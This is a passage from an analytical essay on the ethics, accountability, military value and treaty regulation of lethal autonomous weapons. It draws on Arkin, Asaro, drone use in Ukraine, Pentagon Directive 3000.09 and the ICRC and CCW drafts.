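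In the first version the munition has compliance software and is searching a whole district for three hours. Dust covers the bus, and the recognition system labels it a troop carrier with 91% certainty. The threshold for attacking is 90%. The check for nearby civilians uses the same camera and finds none. At least four people contributed to the deaths:

| Person | Contribution | Clearly at fault if |
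|---|---|---|
| Commander | Launched the munition over a district with a school in it | The army had never tested the software on roads like these |
| Programmer | Trained the recognition system on very few pictures of dusty buses | The programmer knew of the weakness and didn't report it |
| Officer who set the threshold | Chose 90% | Test results had shown that 90% was too low |
| Official who approved the weapon | Relied on tests in clear weather | The approval also covered dusty conditions |

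All four may have behaved reasonably. The commander relied on an approved weapon, and the programmer expected someone else to choose a safe threshold. A threshold of 95% would have saved the children, but the munition would have missed more real carriers, which the officer had orders to avoid. The Patriot shootdown of the British Tornado in 2003 also had several causes, and the crew had followed the rules of engagement.

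If the software keeps a log, investigators can see within minutes that the score was 91 and the threshold 90, whereas a soldier might misremember or lie. Deciding who was at fault is harder than finding the cause. Simpson and Müller's account makes it harder still, because if the authorities have accepted a certain rate of mistakes, nobody can tell from one attack on a bus whether the weapon exceeded it. Investigators would need the record of every attack by weapons of that type.

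In the second version the munition has no legal checks, and the commander has restricted it to two kilometres of road for fifteen minutes. The bus turns on to the road in the tenth minute. Investigators would now ask mostly about the commander's choices, including when anyone last looked at the road and whether the commander knew about the school and when its buses ran. If the launch was at three in the afternoon on a school day, the commander is the obvious person to blame. There may be no obvious person to blame if the launch was at midnight, after an hour of watching an empty road, and the bus was carrying children away from shelling that had just begun.

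A restricted weapon doesn't guarantee that someone can be held responsible for a wrongful attack. Engineers may also be at fault, for example if the timer failed or the maker hid that the target profile matched buses. But there are fewer people to investigate than with compliance software, and courts and officers already know how to judge the main decision, whether to use the weapon, because it resembles the decision to shell a road.

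Responsibility is this clear only if the limits are tight. Sparrow argues that with anti-personnel mines no one takes responsibility for who dies, because chance determines who steps on them. The same is increasingly true of a munition that patrols for nine hours, even if one named officer launched it.

Under either design, the commander would probably not be guilty of a war crime. The International Criminal Court's statute covers attacks intentionally directed at civilians, and this commander honestly expected the targets to be troop carriers. The commander is more likely to face military discipline or a charge of negligence under national law.

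### Typing a name to accept responsibility

Arkin's answer to Sparrow is another piece of software, one of the components that surround the ethical governor. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, describe a prototype "responsibility advisor" that an operator must work through before a mission:

1. The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of their latest training, and a server checks these details.
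2. The operator chooses a mission from a list that a commander has already approved.
3. The advisor displays each obligation to use force in plain language, and the operator ticks a box to accept it. News reports of relevant cases follow.
4. The advisor displays any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training, and the operator accepts those too.
5. The operator types their name to accept responsibility for the mission, and the advisor passes the rules to the governor.

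The design also assigns responsibility to the people who write the rules and those who translate them into code. If two people override the governor's refusal to fire, the robot in effect becomes an extension of them, and they answer for everything it does. Arkin and colleagues suggest it may be wiser to leave this override out, so that the robot can err only by not firing. They also rule out changing the legal rules during a mission, so that the operator knows which are in force.

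The team reports only one small test of the advisor, in which an experimenter played an inexperienced user and tried two missions. One was the funeral in the cemetery. The other came from a video in which an Apache helicopter crew shot three insurgents and then was told to kill the one who was only wounded. The advisor displayed the right rules both times. The team was still studying whether such advice makes people follow the law more closely.

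Accepting responsibility in this way is useful but not enough. It prevents an operator from claiming ignorance of the rules, and it lets investigators identify who accepted responsibility. But the advisor explains what the weapon is supposed to do, and the school bus was hit because the weapon did something else. The operator doesn't learn from the five steps how often the recognition system mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, or in what weather it has been tested, and so accepts a risk without knowing its size. The operator may also be a junior soldier who can't easily refuse a mission that a commander has approved, and people who tick the same boxes every day tend to stop reading them.

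A better version of the form would list the error rates and the conditions tested, and the officer who chose the threshold would also sign it. Signing would probably be most meaningful with a restricted weapon, because the operator can first check a map, a clock and a recent picture of the road. Even then, a signature only establishes who will answer for the attack. The children on the bus never agreed to the risk, and someone's willingness to take the blame doesn't make it acceptable.

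### The dignity objection

Some critics would object to autonomous weapons even if a perfect system of accountability existed. Asaro (2012), in *Human rights, automation, and the dehumanization of lethal decision-making*, argues that people and states have a duty not to delegate the authority to start using lethal force to a machine. He would prohibit autonomous weapons because he thinks nobody should accept "an automated system making the decision to take a human life". In his view, a machine can't appreciate the value of a human life or give reasons for ending one. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, called the use of unmanned systems to deliver force in law enforcement an "affront to human dignity".

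Brand (2023), in *Why reciprocity prohibits autonomous weapons systems in war*, points out that Asaro's argument leaves room for a future machine that does recognise human worth. Brand tries to rule this out by arguing that moral duties bind people who could, in principle, change places. A civilian can demand that a soldier hold fire because the soldier could demand the same if their positions were reversed. A machine doesn't face death as people do, so it can never be part of that relationship, however good its software becomes.

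Both versions depend on treating the machine as the killer. If the commander who launches the weapon is the one who decides to kill, as the ICRC's lawyers hold, there is a mortal person on each side and Brand's relationship seems intact. Jenkins and Purves make a related point in *Robots and Respect* (2016), their reply to a later article by Sparrow with the same title. They see no real moral difference between autonomous weapons and weapons that armies already accept. A gunner who shells a grid reference 20 kilometres away doesn't contemplate the humanity of the people there either. Amanda Sharkey (2018), who opposes autonomous weapons, accepts that other weapons also compromise dignity and advises critics not to rely on the dignity argument alone.

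Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, concedes more to the critics by granting, for the sake of argument, that using such a weapon expresses contempt for enemy soldiers. Most people wouldn't mind if a university sent a robot to exterminate rats in a derelict building, but many would object to a robot that selected people to kill, even an accurate one. Kahn still thinks that failing to protect civilians is a worse violation of dignity, because it destroys their ability to live their own lives, while contempt alone does not do that to soldiers.

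Kahn imagines an officer who must capture a position with either troops who will probably attack civilians or machines that distinguish civilians from fighters very well. He thinks dignity permits using the machines, and requires it if capturing the position would prevent mass atrocities.

The reply works only if the machines are better than human soldiers. Kahn acknowledged in 2022 that he would expect them to outperform well-trained, conscientious soldiers in few if any settings. His example also omits the option of a remotely controlled armed robot, which would keep a person in charge of each shot. Still, the reply is a strong argument against an absolute ban, because it would be odd to protect dignity by letting more civilians die.

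Dean (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapons systems, revulsion, and respect*, answers a different argument, which he attributes to Sparrow, that building killer robots shows disrespect for the many people who find the idea revolting. Dean agrees that this is a reason against the weapons, but he thinks it is fairly weak and that direct concerns about human dignity often outweigh it. If the weapons would save many civilians, public disgust alone is not enough to rule them out.

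### Military objects and the people inside them

Better compliance software does little to meet Asaro's objection. Even an ethical governor that never mistook a civilian for a fighter would still pick out individual people and permit their deaths, which is what he objects to. On Kahn's view, however, more accurate software would strengthen the case for using the weapon.

Restricting autonomous weapons to attacking military objects avoids most of the problem of assigning responsibility for a wrongful attack. A ship's gun that shoots down a missile kills nobody, and destroying an unattended radar requires no judgement about anyone's life. This is part of the appeal of Canning's proposal that machines attack only weapons.

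Tanks and warships complicate this because they have crews. A munition that strikes a troop carrier with eight soldiers inside can kill them all, just as if it had chosen them one by one. Defenders can reply that the munition only had to identify a vehicle, not determine whether anyone was a fighter, and that the commander had already accepted the deaths of enemy soldiers inside vehicles of that type. This is a real difference, but critics could reply that treating eight people as the contents of a vehicle is hardly more respectful than aiming at them. Asaro's duty concerns starting the use of lethal force, and a strike on a crewed vehicle is lethal force however the weapon classifies its target.

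To satisfy him fully, an army would have to restrict its autonomous weapons to attacking targets with nobody in or near them, such as missiles, drones and remotely operated radars. That rules out most tanks and warships today, but more targets will be allowed as armies replace crewed vehicles with uncrewed ones.

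## How much military value does each design keep?

Limiting autonomous weapons to targets with nobody in them would rule out much of what armies want them for. Armies want weapons that can attack without human approval because an enemy can jam the radio link to an operator, some attacks come too fast for people to answer, and there may be more drones than pilots. The war in Ukraine provides evidence on all of this, but mostly from weapons that only home in on a target a person chose.

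### Jamming, speed and too few pilots

Much of the fighting in Ukraine depends on FPV ("first-person view") drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers into a target by video feed. Both sides hunt these pilots. Russian jamming also makes about 90% of Ukraine's FPV drones crash before they arrive, according to a press report quoted by DroneXL (2026), a drone news site. In *Drone Wars*, the British politician Tugendhat says about 30% of Ukrainian drones get through Russian defences.

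The usual remedy is a guidance module. The pilot picks a target on the video feed, and software flies the last few hundred metres even if the link fails. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells one for about $70.

Speed matters most in defence. Russia sends large numbers of Shahed attack drones at Ukrainian cities, and Ukraine increasingly uses small interceptor drones to ram them or blow them up. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026) reported that in June Mykhailo Fedorov, then the defence minister, announced a new interceptor that had automated 95% of the process from launch to destroying a Shahed. Low (2026) describes another, from the start-up MaXon, that takes over once an operator has selected a target and authorised the attack. Another company, SkyFall, is testing interceptors that would launch automatically when radar detects an attack.

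Such systems might eventually let one pilot oversee several interceptions instead of one. That appeals to Ukraine because Russia has far more soldiers. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers, found that the Ukrainian military's central aim is to take soldiers out of direct combat. It also found that soldiers can learn to use drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day.

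### What the numbers show, and who supplies them

According to CSIS, software that guides a drone to its target raises the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. If each drone succeeds with probability *p*, an army needs 1/*p* drones per success on average, which is five to ten without the software and fewer than two with it. This is close to the drop CSIS reports, from eight or nine drones to one or two. DroneXL reports a similar rise in the success rate for The Fourth Law's module, from 20% to 80%, based on preliminary data from brigades.

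Many of the sources for these figures make the software or decided to buy it. "Success" is also loosely defined. CSIS notes that Ukrainian forces expect a strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than on a specific point. Still, the reported rise is large enough that the software would be valuable even if the true figure were half as high.

The Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, puts the success rate much lower for the drones and missiles that Ukraine fires deep into Russia, with fewer than 10% reaching a target, according to Euromaidan Press (2025). Against well-protected sites, about 10 drones arrive out of a salvo of 100 to 150, and each drone costs $20,000 to $80,000. Ukraine therefore spends $2 million to $12 million to deliver about ten small warheads, which often do negligible damage. These are different weapons from FPV drones, so the figures don't contradict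 each other, but better guidance can't help the drones that air defences shoot down on the way.

Guidance software has spread quickly. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built that year. Tugendhat writes that half of the drones it procured in 2025 were meant to have some AI guidance. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that larger, fixed-wing drones with AI targeting, including the American-developed Hornet, began striking Russian supply convoys in the spring of 2026. RSIS (2026), a Singaporean school of international studies, cites 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May by drones with ranges of 30 to 200 kilometres. In the first four months of 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry contracted 300% more drones of this kind than in all of 2025, according to Fedorov in The Kyiv Independent's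 *'Hell is beginning'* (2026).

This evidence also involves commercial interests. Swift Beat, the company behind the Hornet, now calls itself Perennial Autonomy. Its founder, former Google head Eric Schmidt, argues that the war has produced one of the largest revolutions in military affairs in history, as The Insider's *General AI* (2026) reports. Fedorov raised the share of the weapons budget that went to drones and other new technology from 60% to 90% before he lost his job this summer. He told Kramer (2026), in *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, that if he moved to the private sector he would choose a company with a promising new weapon, such as an AI drone then being tested in Ukraine.

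Fedorov's best-known figure is that drones cause about 95% of Russian casualties along the front. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports it as 95% of battlefield strikes, which is a different measure. Either figure would show that drones matter enormously, but would show little about autonomy, because people still choose the targets of nearly all these drones.

### Which weapons choose their own targets?

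| Weapon | What a person chose | What the software chose |
|---|---|---|
| FPV drone with a guidance module | The target | The path over the last few hundred metres |
| MaXon's interceptor | The incoming drone, and whether to attack it | The path to it |
| Ten Ukrainian drones near Bakhmut, 2024 | A field | The soldiers and vehicle to attack |
| Ukrainian drone tested in Crimea | Not disclosed | The target |
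| Russian Molniya drone in Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | A petrol station | Probably which propane tank to hit |

Only the last three might qualify as "autonomous weapons". Both armies have used machine vision on a large scale only to lock on to a target an operator had already chosen, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026). American forces also used AI to help with targeting in this year's war with Iran, but Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) explains that under American practice a human makes the final decision.

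The Bakhmut test is weak evidence that letting drones select their own targets is militarily useful. The account comes from a drone maker, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. The ten drones sent back no video, so their users had to send piloted drones to find out what had happened. Those drones found "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Nobody knows how many targets were in the field, so the test does not establish the military advantage of keeping people in the loop, although one academic concluded that it must have. Still, three hits or fewer from ten drones is no better than the rates CSIS gives for drones whose targets people chose.

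On 6 July a Russian drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that the drone had no antenna and carried a small Nvidia computer, and that Ukrainian investigators found code showing it had been trained to recognise targets such as propane tanks. Ukrainian officials have an interest in publicising Russian autonomous weapons, but reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that they contained its computer.

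But the drone hit a wall on its way to the station, so the deaths seem to have been caused by poor navigation rather than the choice of target. The drone may also not count as autonomous under the American definition, because an operator who sends a weapon to one particular station has arguably selected a "specific target group" and left the software to pick a tank within it.

The boundary is also blurring for systems in which a person chooses the target. CSIS found that recognition software typically works at about one kilometre in combat, up from 300 metres, and at two kilometres in ideal conditions. At such distances, an operator may be approving a box that the software has drawn around a few pixels. The operator still chooses the target, but relies largely on the software to identify it.

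More weapons that actually select targets are probably coming. According to Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* ("Russia's autonomous long-range weapons"), Ukrainian intelligence reports that Russia has drones and cruise missiles that can search for and choose targets. In *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, Kakissis (2026) reports that President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as next year.

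### What choosing its own target adds

If a pilot can see the target before the link fails, a guidance module solves most of the jamming problem without autonomous target selection. A fibre-optic cable trailed behind the drone solves it too, because the pilot needs no radio. Better guidance also saves pilots' time, since one or two flights achieve what otherwise takes eight or nine.

Letting a weapon select its own targets adds the most military value when nobody can see the target at launch and no communications link will work later, or when there are too many targets for people to handle. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, examines three such missions: hunting critical targets, stopping incoming missiles, and denying the enemy terrain, as minefields do. Armies have automated parts of all three for decades, mostly with restricted weapons.

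### What a restricted weapon gives up

Restrictions reduce a weapon's military value little when its target is distinctive and the surroundings are empty. A ship's gun loses almost nothing by firing only at objects that fly towards the ship, and a munition that hunts warship radars does not need to operate over towns. A geographic boundary and a timer are easy to add. They also help friendly forces, because a commander can tell troops to stay out of a particular two-kilometre stretch of road until quarter past two.

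The price rises when targets move. Suppose one enemy lorry an hour passes along a road on average, at random times. The chance that at least one passes within *T* hours is

1 − *e*^(−*T*).

A munition that watches the road for fifteen minutes has about a 22% chance of finding a lorry, while one that can watch for three hours has a 95% chance. The commander can greatly improve the odds by waiting to launch until a surveillance drone spots a lorry. But the restricted weapon is then less necessary, because somebody is already watching the target and could often choose it in person and leave a guidance module to finish the attack.

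Limits on target type reduce military value even more. The supply vehicles that Ukraine's mid-range drones have been destroying are military objectives only because of how they are used, so the ICRC's proposed rule would stop an autonomous weapon from selecting them. A person could still pick a lorry and let the software home in on it. Much of the military success of AI guidance in 2026 would therefore have been possible under the rule, though it would put an army with too few pilots at a disadvantage.

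Deveraux would accept some general limits on targets and situations but would set most restrictions mission by mission, because sweeping restrictions limit a weapon's usefulness. He also warns against letting only very senior officers authorise a launch. A commander who has to wait two hours for permission to attack a mobile missile launcher will probably lose the target.

### What compliance software costs

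Compliance software could recover some of this lost value. If it could reliably distinguish army lorries from farmers' lorries, a munition could wait over the road for three hours and ignore the farmers. But the software also needs computing power, takes time and causes the munition to miss some targets.

The cost of computing hardware matters more for cheap weapons than for expensive ones. CSIS found that Ukrainian companies run small AI models on cheap chips because their drones are expendable. Recognising civilians, emblems and surrenders would probably take more computing power. The Nvidia computers in the Russian drones cost a few hundred dollars each. At $300 each, putting one in every drone that Ukraine built in 2024 would cost about $600 million. The same computer would add less than 1% to the price of a $50,000 long-range drone.

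Delay is a bigger problem for a fast weapon. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. The small language models that Li and colleagues tested as legal checkers on a laptop took about 18 seconds per decision, so the check would take up the whole final approach. A simple image detector that looks for a red cross needs only a fraction of a second, which is one advantage of veto-only software.

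The software will also block some lawful attacks. If it wrongly blocks a fraction *v* of them, and each blocked munition is lost, the army needs 1/(1 − *v*) times as many munitions for the same result. Blocking 20% raises the number by a quarter, and blocking half doubles it. An army might accept a 25% increase for cheap drones, especially if the software let it use them in many more places. It needs fewer extra munitions if they can loiter, because a blocked one with fuel left can look for another target.

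In missile defence, failing to fire at a lawful target is far more dangerous. Suppose ten missiles approach a ship and the software has an independent 5% chance of blocking the shot at each one. The chance that it blocks at least one shot is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The ship's gun needs some way to recognise friendly aircraft, as the Patriot shootdowns showed, but a long series of legal tests could let through a missile that sinks the ship.

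### Enemies who know the limits

Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, commanded the coalition forces that patrolled the skies over northern Iraq. In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, he recalls that Iraqi forces adapted to the law by putting anti-aircraft weapons next to protected sites, which they knew the coalition would not bomb. He had his forces drop inert bombs, which carry no explosive and destroy a target by hitting it.

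A weapon restricted to places without civilians could not have attacked those targets, and veto-only software with the protected sites on its list would probably also have stopped the attack. Arkin's governor searches for a weapon and release position that keep the harm within a limit, so it might have permitted the attack, but only if somebody had already thought of loading inert bombs. Deptula's example mainly shows the value of people who can invent a new tactic.

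When an enemy hides in a town, compliance software has an advantage over a map boundary, because a munition with this software can wait outside and strike an enemy lorry once it has driven clear of the houses. But the software's task becomes much harder if the soldiers drive ordinary vans and wear civilian coats. This disguise makes no difference to a weapon that may attack only tanks and radars, since it would not have attacked these soldiers anyway.

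Restrictions on area and time are easier to keep secret than built-in vetoes. A commander can change the area and time for every mission, so the enemy learns little from a captured munition about where the next one will fly. Software is the same in every copy, so an enemy who read the list of vetoes in one weapon would know which emblem to paint to avoid attack by the others. Ukrainian investigators could read the terrain images and target categories in the Russian drone because they were unencrypted. According to CSIS, Ukraine encrypts its drone software to slow copying, though encryption does not stop an enemy from learning by trial and error.

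It is still unclear how well decoys will work against AI guidance. CSIS reports that AI software counters some decoys and camouflage that fool people, but that its makers must keep retraining it on new battlefield data. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) ("It is no longer possible to stop the development") discusses using dummy targets against AI guidance, as jamming may be becoming less effective. Retraining can also require another legal review, so an enemy who keeps changing tactics makes compliance software harder to maintain than a timer.

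An enemy that hides equipment near civilians also makes that equipment less useful. A radar that stays among blocks of flats can't move with the army it is supposed to protect. A limit that keeps a weapon out of a town may therefore still push enemy equipment into less useful places, although this puts the people in the flats at risk.

### Deptula's case against tight restrictions

Deptula opposes both bans and "excessive restrictions". Russia and China are building autonomous weapons and, in his view, neither is inclined to obey the law of war, so a treaty would restrain only the countries that keep their promises. If the United States falls behind, he argues, a rival may think it can win with a quick offensive. He wants large numbers of cheaper uncrewed aircraft to make up for America's shrinking fleet and deter such an attack.

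Like Arkin, he expects machines without human weaknesses to spare civilians. He adds that better sensors allow smaller warheads and that an uncrewed aircraft can watch a target longer than a crewed one can. A side that finds and attacks targets faster may also end the war sooner.

These hopes are reasonable, but some of the support for them is poor. Deptula writes that autonomous weapons are by definition not indiscriminate because they "can select targets". But a weapon can select its own targets badly, and by his reasoning a landmine would not be indiscriminate. His examples of autonomy already in use include the Javelin anti-tank missile, whose gunner chooses the target, and the Phalanx gun, which is tightly restricted, so neither supports using autonomous weapons with fewer restrictions.

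The argument about rivals is stronger against a total ban than against limits on targets and places. A navy that accepted the ICRC's limits could still use automatic guns against a Chinese missile attack, but it would be at a disadvantage if only its opponent used autonomous weapons to hunt supply lorries along busy roads. Nobody knows how large that disadvantage would be, because no army has yet shown results from large-scale autonomous target selection.

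Commanders also have selfish reasons to want limits. A weapon that behaves unpredictably may attack their own troops. In Ukraine, the two armies use some of the same Soviet-designed vehicles, so a target profile for one side's armour may also fit the other's. The less certain a commander is about where a weapon will go and what it will attack, the more ground friendly forces have to avoid, and the longer they have to avoid it. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System passed its tests but had no military value, largely because Pentagon leaders did not trust it enough to field it.

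Small Wars Journal warns that if both sides field swarms that attack without approval, each will feel pressure to automate its defences, and the systems could escalate a crisis faster than people can intervene. It compares this to a "flash crash", in which trading software sends share prices plunging within minutes. Deptula acknowledges the risk of an arms race and instability but doubts that treaties would reduce it. He prefers deterrence, careful testing and measures to build confidence between rivals. Testing and confidence-building would be easier for weapons whose limits an outsider can understand.

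### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

American demand for this technology is growing fast. On 30 September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*), and each service will set up its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth concluded from Ukraine that an army needs a system built to adapt, rather than one winning type of drone.

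Under a 30 November memo, the Pentagon plans to choose a commander for its Autonomous Warfare Command by 7 January 2027 and to have the command working at a basic level by 1 October. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation. Adversaries' production is part of the reason for the urgency. In *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, a memo from the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), Hegseth wrote that adversaries make millions of unmanned systems a year while the United States has been slow to field them.

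The plans are strong evidence that the Pentagon wants many more drones but, despite the command's name, weaker evidence that it wants them to choose their own targets. The command's approved mission is to build and sustain cheap "unmanned capabilities" in large numbers, and many of those could be drones that a person steers or aims. Hegseth also promised in September that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones, but *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) shows that he was mainly criticizing slow radio-frequency approvals and safety reviews, not limits on what a weapon may attack.

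## What do governments and proposed treaties require of the design?

The Pentagon's main self-imposed restriction on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. It sets standards for design and testing and determines which weapons need senior approval. It doesn't prohibit any type of autonomous weapon or require compliance software. A restricted weapon can meet most of the directive's conditions more easily than one that depends on compliance software.

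### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials told the UN talks in 2018 that "appropriate" is a flexible word. In their view, people can exercise enough judgement by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it by hand. A commander could meet that standard by watching a road and launching a munition that operates for fifteen minutes, or by studying the test results of compliance software and then sending a munition over a whole district for three hours.

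The testing rules require trials of the hardware and software in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its attacks within the time, area and other constraints its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator (Congressional Research Service, 2024). It must also be robust enough to make failures rare and limit their consequences. If machine learning changes how the system operates, the system must be tested again.

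A timer and a map boundary are almost enough to meet the rule limiting how long and where a weapon can operate. Compliance software receives no special treatment, and its makers would have to test it against fake red crosses and fake surrenders, because an adaptive enemy will try both.

Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times, along with the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this process for an urgent military need, but cannot waive the legal review.

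Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against attacks that are very fast or very numerous, if they select only objects as targets
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against objects
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as some kinds of jamming.

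These exemptions favour restricted weapons. A Phalanx gun defending its ship does not need the review, but a munition that hunts radars without supervision and a gun that selects people as targets both do. The officials may approve either of these two. A swarm designed to attack people would need only three signatures if it passed its tests and its legal review.

The Pentagon last revised its rules on autonomous weapons in January 2023, according to a summary that the Congressional Research Service (2026) updated in March. President Trump ordered another revision in a June memorandum, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published it yet. Until it does, the 2023 rules are the best guide to American requirements.

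### The ICRC's treaty proposal

The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot adequately understand, predict and explain. States could use other autonomous weapons only against objects that are military objectives by nature, for a limited time, in a limited area and for a limited number of strikes. They would also have to keep the weapons away from civilians and, where feasible, have a human supervisor who could switch them off.

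This treaty would require weapons to be restricted by design. An army could also add compliance software, but it would still have to observe every limit.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) puts two of these demands into treaty language. The ban on targeting people would cover weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording that closely follows the Mine Ban Treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. It would also cover any weapon whose target profile represents a person. A munition that recognises people in order to spare them would still be legal, because recognising a person would stop the attack rather than trigger it.

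The working paper adds two arguments that do not depend on the laws of war. Police might adopt weapons that target people, even though human rights law allows force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might also get hold of these weapons. Both worries seem reasonable, but they also apply to many remotely controlled drones.

The other clause would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. To illustrate the risk, the ICRC describes a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while, then returns to carrying civilians before the weapon strikes. Compliance software might recognise the bus, but it would also need information about who was using it that day.

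### How the UN draft compares

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to agree on "elements of an instrument", but did not decide whether the instrument would be binding.

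The GGE on LAWS worked from a draft that its Dutch chair kept revising. The 18 December version of the group's *Rolling text* (2025) shares much of the ICRC's approach. Another version followed in July 2026. The ICRC commented on it before the final session, and Human Rights Watch during the session.

| What the ICRC wants | December 2025 draft | July 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on unpredictable weapons | A ban on use if users cannot anticipate and limit the effects as the law requires | The same ban, plus requirements for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability |
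| A ban on weapons that target people | None | None |
| Attacks only on military objectives by nature | Use restricted to "military objects" | No such restriction |
| Limits on target type, time, area and number of strikes | Included as ways to control the weapon's effects | Still included |
| Use only where there are no civilians | A "defined perimeter", though civilians could be inside it | Apparently no perimeter rule |
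| Supervision and an off switch | Timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism such as self-destruction | The ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon |

The ICRC wanted July's negotiators to keep the December restriction to "military objects", which it treats as equivalent to its own rule on objectives by nature. But "military objects" is vague, and a government could argue that it includes a civilian lorry that soldiers are using. The ICRC's own wording would remove that ambiguity.

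The December limits are also weaker than they look in a table. States "should" ensure human judgement and control through measures that include these limits, so a state could choose other measures. The "and/or" in the deactivation clause lets an army use a self-destruct timer instead of a human supervisor. That option suits restricted weapons that cannot rely on a radio link.

### Where compliance software could fit

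Several of the December clauses affect compliance software, though none mentions it. The draft places legal obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines", and calls for a human to assess those obligations. Software could therefore carry out a check, but a commander could not treat its approval as the legal assessment.

Another clause requires users to anticipate and control a weapon's effects, "including by" limiting the operation's scale. The word "including" leaves room for other methods, so a state could argue that software that reliably blocks strikes near hospitals also controls the effects. To make that argument honestly, it would need evidence that the software works where it will be used.

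The draft also says that a weapon should not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during a mission. Arkin's ethical governor could comply, because people set its rules and thresholds beforehand. Software that changed the weight it gave to civilian harm while carrying out an attack probably could not comply. Veto-only software complies most easily, because it can only stop attacks.

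### The text adopted in September

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair told delegates afterwards that the report still contained a definition, prohibitions, a requirement for control and human judgement, and measures to reduce risk. But Austria complained that a few delegations had made last-minute changes, some fundamental, and that important paragraphs were missing. Human Rights Watch listed references to design and development, ethics, predictability and explainability among the losses.

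A small change of wording could matter a great deal for compliance software. In its statement to the final session, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked states to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". The December phrase had been "human judgement and control", but delegates then described the final version as requiring "control and human judgement". A government that wanted to rely on software could now argue that a person supplies the judgement at launch and the software supplies the control afterwards. Others would dispute that reading, but it was harder to defend under the December wording.

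The new definition covers weapons and components working together that are "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target without an operator's intervention, in a way that causes loss of life. According to the UN transcript, the chair explained before adoption that this depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A drone that can search for its own targets would therefore count even if its pilots always chose the target.

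The chair also distinguished, much as the American directive does, between choosing a particular group of targets and choosing only a type of target. A missile that can attack only the target a person gave it, and that uses MinAI to avoid hitting an ambulance, would seem to fall outside the definition.

A network is harder to classify. Earlier drafts covered only "functionally integrated" components, while the adopted text covers components "operating together". The chair considers the two phrases equivalent, but the lawyer Aurel Sari doubts this in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). In a network, one sensor might find a target, a separate program confirm it and the closest launcher fire, so the combination could change with every attack. On Sari's reading, a legal checker running on a distant server might count as part of the weapon and need its own legal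 review.

The report creates no binding rules. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text set no new legal standards and did not require constant direct human control. It also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty.

### Who wants a binding treaty?

In September 2025, 42 countries said they were ready to negotiate from the draft. A year later the number had risen to more than 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

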